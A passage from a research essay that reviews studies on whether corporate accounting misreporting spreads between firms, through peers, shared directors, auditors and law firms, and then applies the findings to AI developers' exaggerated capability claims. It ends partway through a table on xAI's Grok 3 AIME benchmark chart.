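Some of their other results are also evidence against a pause. In 2003–2005, restatements by large firms and restatements announced in press releases were significantly associated with new misreporting. The results for expenses and assets fit a pause better, with coefficients that were slightly negative in 2003–2005 and around 5 in 2006–2008, although the earlier estimates were very imprecise. In the city results, contagion never returned.

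The study undercounts misreporting in its last few years of data because it includes only cases where the firm announced a restatement by the end of 2008. Restatements came an average of 2.6 years after the misreporting began, so many firms that began in 2007 or 2008 would not have restated yet, and the study counts them as honest. The supposed return of contagion therefore rests partly on firms whose misreporting came out unusually quickly.

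If there was a real decline after 2002, the law may not have been the only cause. Kedia and colleagues note that the SEC received a much bigger enforcement budget at about the same time, accounting lawsuits became more common, and auditors could be stricter after the scandals at the energy company Enron and at WorldCom. Their data cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effects of the law's requirements.

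### Investors suspected that peers were already misreporting

Gleason and colleagues found that when one firm restates its accounts, the share prices of its industry peers also fall, especially those of peers with high accruals. The effect was concentrated among revenue restatements by relatively large firms. In WashU's *Restating earnings hurts the company itself, and its peers*, one of the researchers, Nicole Thorne Jenkins, says that investors value a firm at some multiple of its reported profit, and that after a restatement they apply a lower multiple to the part of peers' profits that consists of accruals.

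Suppose two peers each report a profit of $100 million, and investors value each dollar at $15. One peer's profit includes $40 million of accruals and the other's includes $10 million. After a competitor restates, investors value accruals at $13 per dollar. The first peer loses $80 million in market value and the second loses $20 million, although neither has changed its accounts.

Investors are reacting here to accounts that the peers have already published, which suggests they think some peers have been misreporting at the same time as the restating firm. Kedia and colleagues studied what peers do afterwards, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But a fall in the share price gives peers' managers a reason to be more careful, which would work against the effect that Kedia and colleagues found.

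### What the 2026 re-examination found

Lewis-Western and colleagues set out to resolve this tension. They also looked again because mild restatements, the kind the 2015 study had found to be contagious, had become more common, and the technology for monitoring companies had improved.

They replicated the main results of both earlier studies, so the 2015 result doesn't seem to be a calculation error. But the results were sensitive to design choices that affect how the key variables are measured. Once they minimized measurement error, the results strongly favored the conclusion that firms misreport at the same time as a restating firm in their industry or city, and report less aggressively after the restatement.

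Several features of the 2015 method could make its results fragile, though they may not be the ones that Lewis-Western and colleagues changed. The most obvious is its reliance on exact start dates. Suppose firms X and Y both begin misreporting in January 2000 because of the same slump. X restates in June 2001. Y restates in 2004, but admits only to misreporting from January 2002. The data would then show Y starting six months after X's announcement, which would look like contagion even though the slump caused both.

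Errors in dating the start of misreporting can also hide contagion. Kedia and colleagues assume that misreporting begins on the first day of the period a firm corrects, and they report that half of these dates fall in January. If a firm decides in December 2001 to inflate its profit for the whole year, its recorded start date is January 1, 2001. A peer's restatement in July 2001 would appear to have come too late to influence the firm, although the firm's managers had five months to learn from the restatement.

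The measure of hidden misreporting also omits many cases, because it counts only firms that began misreporting within the past year, and firms typically misreported for much longer before restating. A firm that began 18 months ago and still hasn't announced a restatement is in neither the hidden share nor the public share. If the pressure on an industry lasts several years, the hidden share will reflect only part of it. The public share may reflect the rest, since an industry with a lot of old misreporting will also have a lot of restatements.

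Even with this narrow measure, the 2015 study contains some evidence that peers misreport at the same time. In 2000–2002, the coefficient on the hidden share was 14.167 (p < 0.01), compared with 5.297 for the public share. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile added about four firms per thousand for the hidden share and about three for the public share. In the other periods, the hidden share had no significant effect in the industry results.

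The random dates assigned to firms that never restated add some noise, because a different draw would change which restatements fall within the preceding year. The example in Kedia and colleagues' accepted manuscript also contains two mistakes. For a firm called G, which began misreporting on January 1, 2001, they count one industry peer that had restated during 2000, but their list of firms contains two. They also count no peers that had secretly begun misreporting during 2000, but one had begun that September. These mistakes show how easily this kind of counting can go wrong, though not that the real data contain similar errors.

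Lewis-Western and colleagues used several measures of earnings management and found either no contagion or less aggressive reporting after a peer's restatement. Aggressive reporting declined most among firms that had previously used accruals more liberally. Such firms' share prices fell the most in the study by Gleason and colleagues, so they had the most to gain from winning back investors' trust.

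The decline in accruals may not be due to deterrence, because accruals tend to reverse even when firms haven't decided to change their reporting. A firm that books next year's sales this year will have fewer sales left to book next year, so a group of firms with unusually high accruals will usually have lower accruals later. The decline is evidence of deterrence only to the extent that it exceeds the decline at similar firms whose peers had not restated.

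An average can also hide a few imitators. If most firms in an industry become slightly more cautious after a restatement, average reporting becomes less aggressive even if the restatement leads three or four firms in every thousand to start misreporting. The main estimates in the 2015 study were no larger than that. Still, Lewis-Western and colleagues challenge those estimates directly. They reproduced the original result, then showed how much it depended on measurement. Their study is now the stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether public restatements cause peers to start misreporting, and it suggests that restatements generally don't.

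### Misreporting that never came out

Start dates exist only for exposed misreporting, so the 2015 study counts every other firm as honest, including any that misreported without being caught. The problem is worse if the chance of being caught varies, and a restatement may raise that chance for the rest of the industry by leading auditors and regulators to look harder at it.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 firms begin misreporting in an industry with a recent restatement, and 30 of 1,000 do so in an industry without one. If 15 of those firms are caught in the first industry because of extra scrutiny, and only 10 are caught in the second, the data will show 50% more new misreporting in the first, even though the true rates are the same. Kedia and colleagues considered a related objection, that some accounting tricks are easier to detect than others, and replied that managers would learn to avoid the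 easily detected ones. That reply doesn't address closer scrutiny of a whole industry.

Restatement data could also understate the spread. Managers who study a competitor's restatement may learn to avoid the mistakes that exposed it, and the most successful imitators would then never appear in the data. Measures based on accruals help a little, because researchers can calculate them for firms that were never caught. But high accruals are only a reason for suspicion, since an honest firm that is growing fast may have them too.

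Firms that misreport at the same time may still have influenced each other, since managers may feel pressure from a rival whose misreporting hasn't been detected, or learn of its methods privately. Start dates alone can't distinguish such cases from a common cause, so researchers also need to know which firms shared a director, an auditor or former employees.

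## Does misconduct travel through shared staff, directors and auditors?

Misconduct seems to spread between American financial advisers who work together. The evidence that misreporting in company accounts spreads between firms is weaker. Firms that share a director or a law firm are more likely to break the same rules, but it is hard to show that one learned from the other.

Linked firms may show similar misconduct because people with similar standards choose to work together, which researchers call selection, or because the firms face the same pressures. To separate influence from these explanations, researchers need links that formed for reasons unrelated to misconduct.

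### Advisers who gained co-workers through a merger

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) found such links in mergers of financial advisory firms. When both firms have a branch in the same city, the branches combine, and advisers get new co-workers they didn't choose. Gerken says in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious* that it is usually hard to tell contagion from a "birds of a feather" explanation, in which similar people choose to work together.

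The study illustrates the method with a hypothetical merger in which the buyer and the target both have branches in Boston and Chicago. Only the buyer's Boston advisers have a history of fraud. After the merger, the target's Boston advisers work alongside them, while its Chicago advisers get new co-workers with clean records. If the target's Boston advisers then commit more fraud than its Chicago advisers, the reasons for the merger can't explain the difference, because both groups worked for the same firm and went through the same merger.

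Dimmock and colleagues applied this comparison to 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. Advisers were 38% more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if their new co-workers had an above-average rate of past fraud. Since 1.8% of all advisers committed fraud in those three years, that means about five to seven extra offenders per 1,000 advisers.

To see whether chance could produce this result, the researchers assigned advisers to random branches of their merged firm and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. The largest coefficient from these random assignments was 0.155, compared with 0.330 for the real ones. The effect was about the same when they left out supervisors, so lax bosses don't seem to explain it. Lax branch rules don't seem to explain it either. A combined branch would normally keep the buyer's rules, so if rules were the cause, only the target's advisers should change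 their behavior, but the effect was no weaker among the buyer's advisers.

The method still assumes that firms didn't choose their mergers because of fraud at particular branches. The measure of fraud can also include negligence, because it counts customer complaints that nobody withdrew or dismissed. The published version, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), calls this "misconduct" instead. Complaints could also rise without any change in conduct if trouble with one adviser leads a branch's other clients to check their accounts.

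These cases involve individuals mistreating clients rather than executives deciding what a company publishes, but people can carry habits to a new employer. Dimmock and colleagues describe Stratton Oakmont, an advisory firm that regulators expelled from the industry for fraud. Many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new co-workers soon began committing similar frauds. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, now places extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

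### Directors who sit on two boards

*Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion* (Chiu, Teoh and Tian, 2010) studied about 2,400 mostly large American companies from 1997 to 2001. It looked at companies that shared a director with a firm that had begun misreporting in the same year or the previous two years. That misreporting became public only later, through restatements, so the study mainly tests for private influence.

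Companies that shared a director with a misreporting company had an estimated 1.96% chance of starting to misreport in a given year, compared with 0.98% for otherwise similar companies that did not. The effect was strongest when the shared director chaired the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts. It also held when the two companies were in different industries, which is evidence against the explanation that both misreported because of a slump in their industry.

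However, only 118 companies in the sample began misreporting. Of these, 34 shared a director with another misreporter. At the rate for the other companies, about 22 would have, so the raw difference is only about a dozen companies. The study also counts pairs of companies that began misreporting in the same year, where it isn't clear which influenced the other.

A lax director could produce the same pattern without either company learning from the other. To test this, Chiu and colleagues added a variable for all the years such a director served on a company's board, including years before the director had been involved with a misreporting firm. The effect of the link was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), but its coefficient fell only from 0.707 to 0.662. The sample is too small to rule out lax directors as the cause, though the small change gives little reason to think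 they explain most of the effect. Newly hired directors with experience of misreporting didn't significantly increase the risk, which is evidence against companies recruiting such people on purpose.

Chiu and colleagues also found that having misreporting companies nearby no longer predicted misreporting once they accounted for shared directors. The city effect in restatement studies may therefore come partly from directors who serve on several local boards.

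### Stock options with false dates

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies falsely recorded an earlier date, when their shares were cheaper. For example, if an executive receives options when the shares trade at $30, but the company dates the grant to a day when they traded at $20, the executive has an immediate gain of $10 per share, which the company doesn't report as pay.

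The practice, known as backdating, came to wide public attention only in 2006. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, doubted that each company had come up with the idea independently. They found that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also served at a company that had already done so. The increase was about a third of the overall rate, so if 3% of companies backdated, a shared director would add about one percentage point. Sharing an auditor or a location with backdating companies also helped predict which companies would start.

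Bizjak and colleagues had to infer backdating from share prices. They counted a grant as backdated if the shares had done much better after the recorded date than before it. This test could also have picked up some companies that were lucky, or that granted options just before announcing good news.

Dechow and Tan (2017), in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*, instead counted a company as backdating only if it had restated its earnings because of it. This makes wrongly counting an innocent company less likely but misses backdaters that never had to restate. They studied law firms, which advise companies on option plans and give a legal opinion when a company registers the shares. In 13,912 company-years from 1997 to 2006, the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher if the company's law firm had another client that backdated. This held after accounting for shared directors and location.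 Bizjak and colleagues had doubted that law firms played a prominent role, because the authorities had taken no action against outside lawyers.

Dechow and Tan found no sign that companies switched law firms in order to backdate. They suggest that executives came to accept the practice after their lawyers told them other companies did it, much as in the theory of weakening norms. But a law firm could also have given every client the same bad advice without mentioning the others, which would be a common cause rather than spread between companies. Dechow and Tan have no record of what the lawyers said.

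### Weak audit offices

Backdating was less concentrated among the clients of particular audit firms than among those of particular law firms. Dechow and Tan found that at the eight larger audit firms, between 1.4% and 3.7% of clients backdated, a spread that could easily be due to chance. At the 23 larger law firms, the range was from zero to about 14%.

An audit firm has many offices, though, and some may do worse work than others. Francis and Michas (2013), in *The Contagion Effect of Low-Quality Audits*, compared offices where a client had overstated its earnings with offices where none had. In the offices with an overstatement, other clients also had lower-quality earnings, as measured by unusual accruals, for up to five years. The simplest explanation is that some offices do poor audits for years, which wouldn't require their clients to influence each other. The effect could also last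 this long because clients learn from a shared auditor how much misreporting it will tolerate.

### What directors do after an investigation

A director who has seen the consequences of misreporting at one company may try to prevent it at another. Ivanova (2016), in *Board Interlocks and Reputation Spillover Effects*, studied 755 companies that shared a director with one of 205 firms under SEC investigation, in enforcement cases from 1999 to 2014. The study compared each company's accruals in the year before and the year after news of the investigation. If the director joined the company after the news, the study compared the year before and the year after the director joined.

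Across all 755 companies, the fall in accruals was only weakly significant. It was clearer when the SEC was investigating manipulation of operating earnings, such as booking revenue too early. Accruals at companies linked to those cases fell by 2.6% of total assets relative to companies linked to other cases. Part of that difference comes from an apparent rise in accruals at the companies linked to other cases, so the fall at the companies linked to operating-earnings cases was itself smaller than 2.6%.

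The amount of press coverage made no significant difference. Ivanova concludes that directors were responding to what they had learned about investigations, not to embarrassment. Ertimur and Maber (2012), in *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, give another reason to doubt that embarrassment is a strong motive. Directors responsible for pay at backdating companies lost votes and seats there, but directors of those companies did not face similar penalties on their other boards.

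Ivanova found a similar result when comparing the linked companies with unlinked ones of similar size and profitability in the same industries. Audit committees at the linked companies also became more active, which can't be a simple reversal of earlier bookings, as the fall in accruals might be. The fall in accruals mostly faded after a year, but lasted longer where the shared director served on both companies' audit committees.

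### The same director can pass on a method and a warning

Ivanova's result is compatible with Chiu and colleagues' because the researchers studied different stages of misreporting. Suppose a director serves on the boards of firms X and Y. In 2001, X starts booking revenue early. Its auditor doesn't object and its share price rises. When Y's managers suggest doing the same, the director says it has worked at X. In 2003, the SEC opens an investigation and asks X for its sales contracts. The director now knows what investigators look for and how unpleasant an investigation is, and asks to see Y's contracts too.

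In this example, Y misreports while X's misconduct is still secret and becomes more careful once that misconduct is public. Lewis-Western and colleagues found the same sequence when they re-examined industry and city peers, though their data don't show whether shared directors were responsible.

Chiu and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to restate their earnings if they shared a director with a firm that had restated within the past two years. They treat this as evidence that misreporting spreads. It could also mean that honesty spreads, because a director who had just been through one restatement might press the other company to correct its accounts.

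### Environmental claims

Similar effects may exist for disclosures outside the accounts. In *Peer effects of ESG greenwashing within board networks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that making a company's environmental, social and governance record look better than it is spreads among companies with shared directors. They attribute this mainly to information passing through those directors, social pressure and competition within industries. Such claims are closer to an AI developer's safety promises than accounting figures are, but they are harder to study. There are no restatements to identify false claims, so researchers have to estimate the exaggeration by comparing what a company says with some measure of what it does. An error in that measure could make several companies appear to exaggerate when they don't.

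Board connections can also be associated with better disclosure. Li and Ding, in *What Role Do Directors’ Networks Play in Corporate Brownwashing?*, studied Chinese companies in heavily polluting industries from 2012 to 2020. They found that brownwashing, which usually means playing down a company's environmental achievements, was less common where directors were better connected. Chiu and colleagues found weak evidence that companies with more links to honest firms were less likely to misreport. So the effect of a connection probably depends on how the other company behaves.

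### Possible links between AI developers

Misreporting is unlikely to spread between rival AI developers through shared directors, at least in the US, because, as Ivanova notes, the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits a person from serving on the boards of competing companies. But developers may have other links, and the finance studies suggest how reporting habits could spread through them.

- Staff who change employer. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. A researcher who joins a rival knows which test results the previous employer left out and whether anyone noticed. One person may have little effect on a large team, however. Dimmock and colleagues found some evidence that the larger of two merged branches influenced the smaller one more than the reverse.
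- Common investors. An investor with stakes in two developers may see unpublished results from both, and could tell one that its launch charts look modest beside the other's. It could also warn both against exaggeration, since a scandal at either would cost it money.
- Shared evaluators. An outside laboratory that tests models for several developers is in a similar position to the law firms in the backdating scandal. It could tell one client what another got away with, or it could simply be lax with all of them.
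- Shared data suppliers. A company might sell several developers training tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. All their scores would then rise together, but from a common cause, not contagion.

Researchers would need something like the adviser mergers to test any of these routes. Suppose a developer buys a smaller company with a record of inflated scores and places the acquired staff in some teams but not others. If those teams later published more inflated results than the rest, the new staff would be a likely cause, provided the developer hadn't assigned them to teams already inclined to exaggerate.

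## What do honest rivals do when they believe false numbers?

A false report can change what rivals do without making any of them dishonest. They may build more, cut prices or lay off staff to keep up with results that never happened. The usual example is WorldCom, which misled the telecommunications industry about the growth of internet traffic and its own profits.

### What WorldCom claimed

*The Failure of Good Intentions* (Sidak, 2003) reports that from 1996 onward, executives at WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet said internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in one year and almost 2,000-fold in three. If it doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold in three years. A carrier deciding how much fiber-optic cable to lay would plan very differently in the two cases.

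Sidak argues that rivals had good reason to believe WorldCom. Carriers kept their traffic data secret, WorldCom's network carried about 37% of all internet traffic, and senior government officials repeated the claim. But some people in the industry probably knew better. In PBS Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* (2003), the telecommunications analyst Scott Cleland says that the companies knew the premise was wildly inflated, and that nobody had an incentive to burst the bubble. Researchers at AT&T's laboratory warned in 2001 that much of the funding for new network technology seemed to depend on unrealistic growth rates. So some carriers may have built for traffic they doubted would come, because their investors expected it.

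WorldCom's false profits began in 1999. The company paid other telephone companies to use their networks, and it hid part of this expense, known as line costs. At first it drew down reserves, including some set aside for other purposes. This cut its reported line costs by about $500 million in 1999 and $2.8 billion in 2000, according to Sadka (2006), in *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*. WorldCom then began recording line costs as investments, which let it spread the expense over many years. For 2001 it reported a pre-tax profit of about $2.4 billion, although it had lost about $660 million.

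### How AT&T and Sprint responded

Executives at Sprint and AT&T studied WorldCom's results and couldn't work out how to match them. William Esrey, who ran Sprint, recalled that "we kept asking ourselves what we were doing wrong". At AT&T, vice chairman Charles Noski discussed spending $2 billion to $4 billion on better systems, according to Beatty and colleagues. AT&T's chief executive, Michael Armstrong, later blamed WorldCom's fraud for decisions to cut 20,000 jobs and break up the company. These executives may be right, but they had a motive to blame WorldCom for decisions that had turned out badly.

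The evidence that false traffic figures caused overbuilding is mixed. The Eastern Management Group, a consulting firm, concluded that WorldCom's projections had misdirected a significant share of the $90 billion that carriers invested in long-distance networks. Sidak also gives an innocent explanation for the unused capacity. Engineers had learned to send more than 100 channels of data down a strand of fiber that once carried two, so carriers had far more capacity than they had expected. Sidak doesn't estimate how much of the excess came from each cause.

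Sidak, whom telecommunications companies had hired to analyze the fraud, estimated what it cost other companies' shareholders, using share prices around June 26, 2002, just after WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion in accounting errors. After adjusting for the wider market, Sidak put the three-day loss at $2.5 billion for AT&T and Sprint and $5.3 billion for six equipment makers. The larger figure is not statistically significant, because the share price of Cisco, by far the most valuable of the six, barely moved. The falls at Sprint and several smaller equipment makers were much clearer. But investors may have valued these companies less because they now doubted the companies' accounts or expected less demand, so the losses don't measure the harm from earlier bad investments.

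Sadka's explanation of how WorldCom hurt its rivals works even if they didn't believe its accounts. A company that claims to have low costs must behave as if it does, or investors will ask why it isn't undercutting its competitors. In a simplified, invented version of Sadka's model, the market price is $12 and it costs a firm q² dollars to make q units. The firm does best by selling 6 units, which bring in $72 and cost $36, for a profit of $36. If it claims that its costs are half as high, it has to sell 12 units, as a firm with those costs would. It then takes in $144 and reports costs of $72 and a profit of $72, but its real costs are $144, so it earns nothing.

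The example leaves out the effect of the extra output on the market price. In the full model the price falls, and honest rivals face the lower price whether or not they trust the firm's accounts.

Carriers' average revenue per minute for interstate and international calls fell from 14 cents in 1999 to 10 cents in 2001. Over the same period, operating margins fell from 32% to 30% at AT&T and from 30% to 25% at Sprint. Sadka notes that two Canadian carriers had no such decline, and concludes that WorldCom's pricing was responsible. But two companies in another country are a weak comparison, and WorldCom wasn't the only source of competition. Its market share slipped from 23.7% to 23.5%, while AT&T's fell from 40.4% to 37.5% and Sprint's from 9.8% to 9.3%. All three were losing customers to smaller carriers, which could also have driven prices down.

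Sadka's estimate of the harm to competitors is small, about $500 million a year, compared with $49 billion for WorldCom itself. The calculation is very rough. It derives the demand for telephone service from just two years of prices and sales, and Sadka warns that the small effect on competitors depends on the type of competition assumed.

Sadka and Sidak also disagree about WorldCom's motives. Sidak suggests that WorldCom may have used the fraud to drive efficient rivals out of the market. Sadka replies that a company trying to keep competitors out would have played down the growth of the internet, since the exaggerated forecasts attracted new entrants. Sadka thinks WorldCom's managers falsified the accounts for their own gain, then set prices to match the false accounts.

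### Did rivals have to commit fraud or look like losers?

In an essay quoted in Princeton CITP's *Why CEOs and Companies Break the Law*, software executive Ben Horowitz claimed that they did. His example of an honest loser is Armstrong, whom the press ridiculed and AT&T then fired.

AT&T's experience shows that honesty could be expensive, but also that rivals could respond without fraud. AT&T and Sprint were the large carriers investors could most easily compare with WorldCom, so they should have been under the most pressure to cheat. They responded with lower prices, job cuts and new spending, and no comparable accounting fraud came to light at either company.

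The SEC did bring cases against two smaller rivals, Qwest and Global Crossing, over their accounts. In 2004 it accused Qwest of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002. Qwest paid $250 million to settle without admitting or denying the allegations. In a case settled in 2005, the SEC alleged that Global Crossing had failed to properly disclose deals in which carriers swapped network capacity with each other, but it didn't charge the company with fraud.

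Neither case is good evidence for Horowitz's claim. By Sadka's account, both companies were taking market share from the big three carriers during WorldCom's fraud, so they didn't obviously look like losers. Both had also spent heavily on networks and needed to show growing revenue. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, five months before WorldCom admitted its errors. According to *The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr, 2002), it was one of 23 telecommunications companies that went bankrupt in about two years. A slump on that scale could have tempted several companies to misreport independently.

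Misreporting could also have spread through the capacity swaps. Qwest and Global Crossing sold capacity to each other, and such a deal could raise reported revenue at both companies. A carrier that wanted to use swaps to make its accounts look better needed a partner, so it had a reason to involve another company. This kind of contagion would have had little to do with WorldCom's false profits.

### Evidence from other frauds

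Beatty and colleagues tested whether rivals of other companies also spend more during a fraud. A 2011 draft of their study covers 35 Fortune 500 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud, each in a different industry, and 2,305 peers in those industries. It compares the peers' capital spending (on buildings and equipment, for example) with that of firms in neighboring industries. If spending rose by 8% among the peers and 2% among the neighbors, the estimated effect of the fraud would be 6 percentage points.

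Peers' capital spending rose by about 20%, relative to the neighboring firms, in the first and second years after a fraud began. It rose more when the fraud was larger, with a difference of about 32% of peers' earlier spending between the smallest and largest thirds of overstatements. Only frauds involving revenue had a significant effect, perhaps because false sales make demand for the whole industry look stronger.

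An obvious objection is that a boom could cause both the fraud and the spending. Beatty and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They checked the timing. Peers' spending was not significantly higher in the year before the fraud or the year it began, and it returned to normal in the year after the fraud ended.
- They compared industries. Earlier research suggested that booms lead to fraud mainly in competitive industries, but the increase in spending was not significantly larger there, or in fast-growing industries.
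- They compared divisions of the same company. Peers increased spending more in the divisions that competed with the fraudulent firm than in their other divisions.

The third test is especially useful because a company's general optimism or access to cheap money should affect all its divisions. None of the tests fully rules out a boom confined to one industry that started around the same time as the fraud. The sample also includes only frauds that the SEC found.

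Other results suggest that peers were honestly mistaken. Their executives bought more shares in their own companies during the fraud, which is unlikely if they knew the industry's prospects were exaggerated. The extra investment was also less closely related to later cash flow than the peers' earlier investment. Stock analysts may have helped spread the false impression. The increase in spending was concentrated in industries where many of the same analysts covered both the fraudulent firm and its peers, even after accounting for similarities between the firms. Those analysts also became more favorable toward the peers.

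*Do False Financial Statements Distort Peer Firms' Decisions?* (Li, 2016) extended the research to a larger set of companies that faced enforcement by the SEC or the Justice Department. Li found that misstatements also distorted peers' decisions about research, advertising and prices. The distortions were smaller at large peers and those with abler managers. Such firms should be better at spotting implausible figures, so this fits the idea that peers were making mistakes. The distortions were larger in industries where more firms misstated their accounts. That could mean several false reports are more convincing than one, but an industry-wide boom could produce the same pattern.

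### What happens after the correction

If false figures lead rivals to invest too much, the rivals should lose value when the figures are corrected, and then invest less. The working paper by Durnev and Mangen, which covers 785 restatements and about 8,500 competitors, supports the first prediction because the rivals that invested least efficiently lost the most value. It measures efficiency by how much value an extra dollar of investment created in each industry. The average was 77 cents, and anything below a dollar means that companies invested too much. This pattern doesn't show that the restated accounts caused the inefficiency, because companies in a booming industry might both waste money and misreport.

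*Corporate investments*, the published version (Durnev and Mangen, 2008), examines the second prediction. Competitors' investment fell by between 3% and 16% in each of the three years after a restatement, compared with firms in other industries. For every 2.5 percentage points that a competitor's share price lost as investors reacted to the announcement, its later investment was lower by about 6% of the average.

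Durnev and Mangen took all their comparison firms from industries with no restatements between 1997 and 2002, which they themselves call problematic. Many of the restating firms were in business services, computing and electronics, where investment would probably have fallen after the technology boom anyway. Industries without restatements may have had a milder slump. The study's stronger evidence is that the investment cuts varied with the news in each restatement, though a falling share price could also reflect other bad news about a competitor's prospects.

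Newer research suggests that rivals respond less to the figures themselves than these studies imply. Ditzen and colleagues found that the direct effect of restatements on peers' investment was "economically modest at most". Most of the spillover came from firms responding to one another's investments. Suppose a false report persuades firm B to spend an extra $10 million. Firm C sees B expanding and spends $6 million to keep up, and B then adds another $3 million. The false report directly caused only $10 million of the $19 million in extra spending. C might never have read the report, so correcting it might not change C's plans.

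### Honest overreaction among AI developers

An AI developer's exaggerated claim could likewise push its rivals to spend more or move faster. Suppose developer A falsely announces that its new model can do a week of an engineer's work without help. Developer B believes this, brings its own release forward and cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to three. If B's system card accurately reports three weeks of testing, B hasn't misreported anything, but its customers still get a less thoroughly tested model. If B writes that it completed its usual eight weeks, A's false claim has led to a second false claim. Some safety frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, so a false belief that a rival has done this could lead a developer to relax its own.

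AI developers have changed their plans because of rivals, but the best-known cases involved real products. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to speed up its product reviews and reconsider how much risk to accept when releasing AI, after the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. That success was real and anyone could try ChatGPT, so the case shows that competition can put pressure on testing even when nobody has made a false claim.

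In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called R1, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". R1's abilities were real, and outsiders could test them because DeepSeek had published the model. DeepSeek had also said that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, and many readers mistook this for the full cost of development. The figure was not false, because DeepSeek's technical report had said that it covered only the final training run and not the earlier research and experiments. Altman's post didn't say which releases OpenAI would bring forward or whether it would do less testing.

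In both cases, outsiders could quickly check what the rival's model could do. WorldCom's traffic claim lasted for years because only WorldCom had the data. The closest equivalents in AI are claims about unreleased models, future demand or how much AI has sped up a company's own research. A developer might commit billions of dollars to data centers because of such a claim, and it couldn't easily undo that spending if the claim proved false.

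An honest mistake of this kind could still lead to misreporting. If the customers B expected never arrive, B will have expensive data centers, disappointed investors and a reason to exaggerate its own results. If B does exaggerate them, it will be misreporting because of A's false claim, perhaps years later.

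## Have exaggerated capability claims spread among AI companies?

AI developers have published misleading claims about what their models can do, and one defended a misleading chart by pointing to a rival's. But no study seems to have tested whether exaggeration by one AI developer leads others to exaggerate, as Kedia and colleagues did for restatements. The large studies cover ordinary companies that use AI, and the evidence on developers comes from a few disputes in which outsiders noticed something wrong.

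### Companies that use AI

AI washing means overstating how much a company uses AI, invests in it or can do with it. The SEC has brought cases over it. Ju (2025) studied whether American companies do more AI washing when their rivals are technologically strong, in *Caught up in the AI rat race*.

Ju ranked each company against its closest competitors on two ten-step scales, one for how much of its annual report's discussion of past and current investments concerned AI, and one for the share of its staff who listed AI skills on LinkedIn. A company's score is its discussion rank minus its staff rank. A company at step 8 for discussion and step 3 for staff scores +5, which counts as washing, while the opposite ranks give −5, which Ju calls hushing. The average score across 26,333 company-years from 2011 to 2023 was −0.9, so exaggeration was not the norm by this measure. In a smaller sample based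 on earnings calls, the average was +0.5.

Competitive pressure could raise or lower the score. A company that seems to be falling behind has a reason to exaggerate, because investors reward AI. But describing real AI projects also shows competitors what to copy, so companies under pressure might say less. Ju gives the example of Microsoft, whose 2021 announcement that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-3 to business customers helped prompt Google to speed up its own plans.

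Ju found that the first effect was stronger. The measure of pressure compares the research spending of a company's rivals over five years with the company's own. An increase of one standard deviation in pressure went with a score 0.78 steps higher, or 14.9% of a standard deviation in the score. This effect is modest because the measure is logarithmic, and an increase of one standard deviation means that the ratio of rivals' spending to the company's own grows about 20-fold. The effect remained when Ju used only the variation in pressure linked to tax credits for rivals in other states.

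Ju also estimated the effects on talk and staffing separately, and reports that talk rose more. Those estimates look less reliable because they imply that a one standard deviation increase in pressure raises AI talk by 1.34 standard deviations. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the small effect on the gap, and may come from mismatched units.

Secrecy seems to limit the effect. According to the abstract of Ju (2026), *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, the effect is weaker where companies have more to lose by revealing their plans. According to another abstract, for *Caught up in the AI rat race*, it disappears in those cases. AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet about training methods, but less reason to hide a benchmark score, since a rival can learn little from it about how to build the model.

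These results don't show that exaggeration spreads between companies, because the pressure in Ju's study comes from rivals' real research spending, not their exaggerations. The ranking would also miss the worst case, in which every company in a group doubled its talk about AI without hiring anyone, because all the ranks would stay the same and no company would look like a washer. Ju did test whether a company's AI washing leads its rivals to spend more on research, as WorldCom's false figures may have done, and found no sign of it.

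A Chinese study seems closer to the question because it measures AI washing by a company's peers. *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the AI-related sentences in the annual reports of 5,424 listed companies into concrete facts and vague aspirations. A company's washing score rises with the number of vague sentences in its report. This is a crude test, since an honest company can have vague plans.

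Li and colleagues describe AI washing as contagious, but their main results concern how many green patents companies apply for. They report that companies apply for fewer when their peers do more AI washing. When they also include the company's own AI washing, the peer effect shrinks to −0.054 with a standard error of 0.041. They mark this estimate as statistically significant, but an estimate only 1.3 times its standard error normally isn't.

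The study's closest measure of imitation comes from a preliminary step in another calculation, where a company's washing score was about 0.62 points higher for each additional point in its industry's average. Imitation would produce that pattern, but so would a new AI product that prompted every company in the industry to talk about AI. The scores are also from the same year, so they can't show which companies exaggerated first.

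### Grok 3 and the 64 attempts

xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk, published its launch post *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) on February 19, 2025. Its charts included scores on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and made the Grok 3 models look better than OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

The chart's tallest bars for Grok gave the model 64 attempts at each problem and counted its most common answer. This can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. On a single attempt it will probably fail, but its most common answer over 64 attempts will almost certainly be the right one. The chart gave o3-mini-high's score for single attempts only. These are the figures, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*:

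| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
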